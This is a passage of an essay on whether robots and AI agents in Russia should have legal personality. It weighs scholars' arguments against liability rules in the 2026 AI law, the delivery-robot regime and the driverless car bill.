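Almost ten years after Grishin's proposal, robots are still property in Russia. Parliament passed a law on artificial intelligence in July 2026 but left responsibility for robots to later rules. Legal scholars still disagree about whether robots need rights. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis defend legal personality as a tool that lawmakers may one day want. Laptev's *The Concept of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Responsibility for Its Work* (2019) would put it off for decades, and Uvarkin's *The Autonomy of a Person and the Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) rejects it.

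### Does a legal person need a will?

Uvarkin's main objection is that a robot has no will. He borrows from Kant, who called a will autonomous when it is a law to itself, and argues that only a being that forms its own intentions can hold rights. Engineers use the word differently, calling a machine autonomous if it can run without outside control. In 2017 two Facebook chatbots practising negotiation developed a language of their own, but Uvarkin points out that they were still doing the job their developers had set them. Refusing to do it might have been a sign of autonomy. He accepts that AI systems already calculate and analyse better than humans, but thinks this is irrelevant. Valery Zorkin, the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court, took the same position in a 2024 speech that Uvarkin quotes.

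Gadzhiev was a judge of that court when he and Voinikanis gave the opposite answer. They write that the Latin word *persona* first meant an actor's mask, and that Roman lawyers used it for a role a human being plays, not for the human being. Indian courts treat Hindu idols as persons that can own property and sue through a human guardian. In 2000 India's Supreme Court gave the same status to the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture. Some countries once treated ships as persons too. They quote the American scholar Bryant Smith, who explained in 1928 that treating a ship as a person helps the law control its owner and other people but doesn't change how the ship behaves.

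These examples show that a legal person doesn't need a will. But an idol's legal status serves the interests of its worshippers, and a ship's serves those of its owners and creditors. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis accept that robots would need a similar justification, and want lawmakers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks, as the American judge Richard Posner proposed for animals. Uvarkin also concedes that companies got their status for practical reasons, not moral ones, so the two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest.

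Nathalie Nevejans, who wrote a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in 2016, made a harsher version of the objection. She warned that electronic personality would blur the line between human and machine, and that robots might gain rights to life, dignity and even a pension. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis reply that lawmakers can make a robot a person for one purpose and in one kind of legal relationship. The 2016 draft did roughly that, since it dealt with property, contracts and debts.

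### Companies have people behind them

Uvarkin denies that the comparison with companies supports legal status for robots. Under Article 53 of the Russian Civil Code, a company acts through its governing bodies, and he traces every decision those bodies make back to human beings.

This objection applies less to the 2016 draft than it would to a plan for fully independent robots, because the possessor would have managed the robot-agent through its settings. But if somebody controls the robot closely enough to resemble a company's director, the law could treat the robot's contracts as that person's own without giving the robot legal status.

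Laptev comes close to saying this. The term "robot-agent" reminds him of an agency contract, in which an agent acts for a principal and at the principal's expense. He doubts that a robot can act in its own interest, except in an "operational" or "technical" sense, and he thinks the purpose of robots is a reason to give the rights and duties to the principal. He still likes that the draft treats a robot sometimes as a holder of rights and sometimes as a thing, but he wants lawyers to work out criteria for when each applies.

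Gadzhiev and Voinikanis answer that the category of legal entity is flexible. Russian law already counts Cossack societies and peasant farms as legal entities, so they argue that lawmakers could one day add robots as a special kind, or treat them as "quasi-subjects" to which some of the rules apply by analogy. However, Cossack societies and peasant farms consist of people, so although they show that the category is broad, they don't show that it can include something with no human members.

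Uvarkin also argues that the new status would be redundant because companies already serve to separate property and risk. A courier firm can put its robots in a subsidiary to keep debts arising from them separate from the rest of its business. The Russian internet company Yandex already has one for its delivery robots, a limited company called Robodostavka, according to the legal news agency RAPSI in *Courts Fine Delivery Robot Operator for Breaking Traffic and Parking Rules* (2026).

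The best reply is probably that the draft would have cost firms less. A firm with a thousand robots would not want to set up a thousand companies, and the draft would have let it separate each machine's debts with a public declaration instead. That would be convenient for the owner, but the firm's customers would be dealing with a thousand small debtors instead of one large one.

### Would separate assets let owners escape?

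Uvarkin expects that a new legal person would only relieve the developers and operators who actually caused the harm of responsibility. Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the European Parliament, made a similar argument in a February 2017 debate and added that powerful lobbies would be delighted.

Neither was discussing the Russian draft. Uvarkin cites Arkhipov and Naumov's 2017 companion article on will and legal personality but does not examine the draft's provisions.

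Laptev does examine them, but he raises the opposite objection. He questions whether a robot-agent's owner and possessor should also be liable for it if it has its own property and is liable for its own debts. The draft compromised by capping their liability, which leaves it open to both objections.

Laptev suggests that if robots become legal persons, a robot's creator should pay any compensation the robot cannot, unless the robot's behaviour could not reasonably have been foreseen. He takes this exception from criminal law, where accomplices do not answer for a crime that one of them commits outside the common plan. The exception is a bad fit for robots, because unpredictable behaviour is the main reason people give for wanting robots to have legal personality, and in those cases victims could not turn to the creator for what the robot failed to pay.

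Gadzhiev and Voinikanis concede that if a robot cannot compensate for the harm it does, the need to recognise it as a person becomes doubtful. They would let robots build up funds in various ways, including insurance. The printed draft did not meet their condition, because it set no minimum sum and did not make insurance compulsory.

### Compensation without a new person

Gadzhiev and Voinikanis's case for legal personality depends on a gap in the existing rules. Suppose a drone that learns from experience injures a bystander. If its software was defective, the manufacturer should pay, and if its owner trained it badly, the owner should. But a machine that learns is never fully predictable, and the injury may be very hard to trace to anything either of them did. Making the robot itself liable would be one way to fill the gap.

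They mention two others. The state could require owners to register and insure their robots, or apply the doctrine that makes employers liable for their employees' actions. They also quote Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who argued in a 2011 book that holding artificial agents liable would both compensate victims and make the way lawyers talk about such agents more coherent. That coherence may matter to legal theory, but it would do little for an injured bystander.

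Laptev thinks Russian law already covers most of the problem. Courts can apply the no-fault rule on sources of increased danger by analogy. Under Article 1095 of the Civil Code, a person harmed by a defective product can also choose to claim from either the seller or the manufacturer, again without having to prove fault. Laptev expects robots to remain property for the next few decades and does not expect them to gain legal personality before the middle of the century.

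The possessor's no-fault liability handles the drone case better than Gadzhiev and Voinikanis allow. An injured bystander has to establish only that the drone caused the injury and who possessed it, not why it misbehaved. The rule works badly when the possessor has no money, but compulsory insurance would fix that without making the robot a legal person.

### What lawmakers did after 2016

On 16 February 2017, two months after Grishin's proposal, the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil-law rules for robots. According to Gadzhiev and Voinikanis, the resolution set out two models for future legislation: liability without fault, and liability for whoever was best able to reduce the risk. It held that, for the time being, a human and not the robot should be responsible. It raised "electronic persons" only as a long-term possibility for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Mady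 Delvaux, who presented the report, told members that it asked the European Commission to study the consequences of all the options.

The Russian draft was bolder in this respect. It would have offered legal capacity straight away, and not only to the most sophisticated machines.

Naumov, one of the two drafters, later wrote a model convention on robotics and AI with Andrey Neznamov, in 2017, for the Russian research centre Robopravo. According to Laptev, the convention applies to researchers, funders, manufacturers, owners, users and state bodies, and covers robots as well as AI systems "in any form". In August 2020 the Russian government approved a concept for regulating AI and robotics up to 2024. Uvarkin cites its passage on finance, which called for separate rules for each use of AI. In January 2022 the press reported a bill on robots.

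Volodin, the Duma's speaker, had mentioned 2022 as a possible date for robot laws. The Duma passed its law on AI on 8 July 2026, according to its announcement *Law on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Russia Adopted* (2026). Pavel Krasheninnikov, who chairs the Duma's committee on legislation, called it Russia's first bill of its kind. Vladimir Putin had signed it by 26 July, and its provisions took effect on 1 September, as the news agency Prime reported in *AI Regulation Provisions Take Effect in Russia* (2026).

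The law is mostly industrial policy. It defines artificial intelligence, divides powers between government bodies and supports Russian developers. It also creates two categories of favoured AI model. Goncharuk (2026) explains in *Putin Signs Framework Law on AI Regulation* that "national" models may contain open foreign components but "sovereign" ones may not.

Kulikov and Kapranov (2026), in *State Duma Adopts Law on Artificial Intelligence*, joke that a neural network now "has the right", a phrase from Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, but report that lawmakers will decide later what robots are entitled to and who is responsible for them. None of the official or press accounts of the law mentions legal personality for robots or AI. The version that passed its first reading treated AI as a thing rather than a holder of rights. It defined artificial intelligence as a set of technological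 solutions and a large AI model as a computer program, according to the Moskva news agency in *State Duma Approves Bill to Support AI Development*.

Laptev mentions one official act in favour of a robot, Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a humanoid, which he considers the first official recognition of a robot as having rights. But a symbolic grant of citizenship to one robot doesn't settle who would pay its debts.

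Russia has roughly followed the order that Arkhipov and Naumov proposed in 2017, first a government strategy and then a framework law. It has not taken their next step, amending the Civil Code to create robot-agents.

### Delivery robots and driverless cars

Delivery robots are a fair test of the drafters' warning about regulating too late, because they work on public pavements. The motoring magazine *Za Rulem* reported in *Accident with a Robot Courier* (2026) that by mid-2026 the robots were a familiar sight in Moscow, St Petersburg and Kazan and were completing hundreds of thousands of orders a year. It added that their commercial value was still not quite obvious.

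Russia had about a thousand of these robots by the autumn, all belonging to Yandex, and no federal rules for them. Open Systems (2026), in *Delivery Robots Will Obey Uniform Traffic Rules*, reports that Yandex proposed an experimental legal regime in May 2025, a temporary set of rules that lets companies test technology ordinary law does not yet cover. The regime took effect at the end of September 2026 and will run for three years in 34 regions. The draft rules limited the robots to 25 kilometres an hour and required them to give way to pedestrians, according to Kapranov (2026) in *Delivery by the Rules*. The authorities expect up to 12,000 robots by 2027, according to Kapranov, or by the end of the trial, according to Open Systems.

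The robots spread without a special legal status or even rules of their own. When they broke existing rules, the courts held the company responsible, so nobody needed to decide whether a robot can commit an offence. RAPSI found that Moscow courts had held Robodostavka liable more than 18 times in a year for its robots' traffic and parking violations.

This is good evidence that ordinary law can find somebody responsible, but these cases were easy because the offences were minor and the defendant belongs to one of Russia's largest technology companies. The cases don't show what would happen if a pedestrian were seriously injured, or if the robot belonged to a small firm with no insurance. Grishin was thinking mainly of household robots, whose owners will often have less money than Yandex.

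Driverless cars have taken a similar path. Companies have been testing them under experimental regimes, and on 13 November 2026 the government sent the Duma a bill with permanent rules, which it wants to take effect on 1 September 2027. The bill, as RAPSI describes it in *Government Submits Driverless Transport Bill to the State Duma* (2026), covers cars that drive themselves but may need a driver to take over, and cars that need no driver. Each car would need compulsory liability insurance and a "black box" that records how the car was working.

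Under the bill, whoever controlled the car's movement at the time would pay for the harm. If that person did not have to pay, the owner would, because the car is a source of increased danger. An insurer that has compensated a victim could recover the money from an owner who had not installed a compulsory software update, if that caused the accident or made the damage worse. A foreign manufacturer would need a representative in Russia who provides a bank guarantee and shares liability for defects.

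CNews summed up a June version of the bill in the headline *Owners, Not Developers, Will Pay for Accidents with Driverless Cars in Russia* (2026). When the government submitted the November version, the transport ministry said the manufacturer or the developer of the driving system might also be liable, depending on the circumstances (Prime, *Transport Ministry Explains Liability for Accidents with Driverless Cars*, 2026).

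Like the 2016 draft, the bill has the weakness of leaving a central term open. It does not specify who "controls" a car that is driving itself. The candidates might include the owner, the software company and the remote operator, whom the bill requires for fully driverless trips. The car is not one of them, however, and the owner's liability and the insurance should usually give a victim somebody to claim from while the others argue.

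The criminal-law part of Grishin's plan is also unfinished. The transport ministry has until September 2027 to prepare amendments to the criminal and administrative codes on the misuse of driverless vehicles.

Grishin and the drafters were partly right about timing. Robots did arrive before the rules, and *Za Rulem* was still asking in 2026 who would be responsible for an accident with a robot courier. Their stronger claim, that late regulation would be impossible, looks wrong so far. The government wrote its rules for delivery robots when there were about a thousand of them and it expected twelve times as many. It could also draw on experience nobody had in 2016, because Yandex's robots had been on the streets for some time. Anton Nemkin, a member of the Duma's information technology committee, made a related case for the AI law, saying deputies had deliberately left out detail so that the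 rules could change with the technology.

### AI agents without a body

Much of the software that now acts on people's behalf has no body. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user, might run on a server and book flights or order office supplies. The 2016 draft excluded software without a physical device, so such an agent could not have become a robot-agent, even if it made contracts.

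The printed text of the draft excludes the fairly simple computer programs that businesses had used for decades. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis thought the draft's robot-agents raised no serious problem of personality because the drafters seemed to have such programs in mind. They either missed the exclusion or were describing another version of the draft.

Requiring a body has some merit. Laptev argues that lawyers should not consider an AI's personality apart from the hardware it runs on, because otherwise the AI would lose the separate property that lets it pay its debts. Unlike the draft, he would accept a computer processor as well as a robot. But even a processor is a poor way to identify an agent that can move between servers or run in many copies at once.

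For now the law attributes a program's actions to the people and companies that use it. Uvarkin gives the example of trading robots, programs that buy and sell shares. The Bank of Russia's rules class those used by investment advisers as computer programs, and he considers their orders to be the client's own. That doesn't settle who bears the loss when the program makes a mistake. Roman Mezentsev, an independent technology expert whom Kulikov and Kapranov interviewed about the new AI law, wants the rules to specify whether the user, the company that deployed the model or the developer pays when its false output causes damage.
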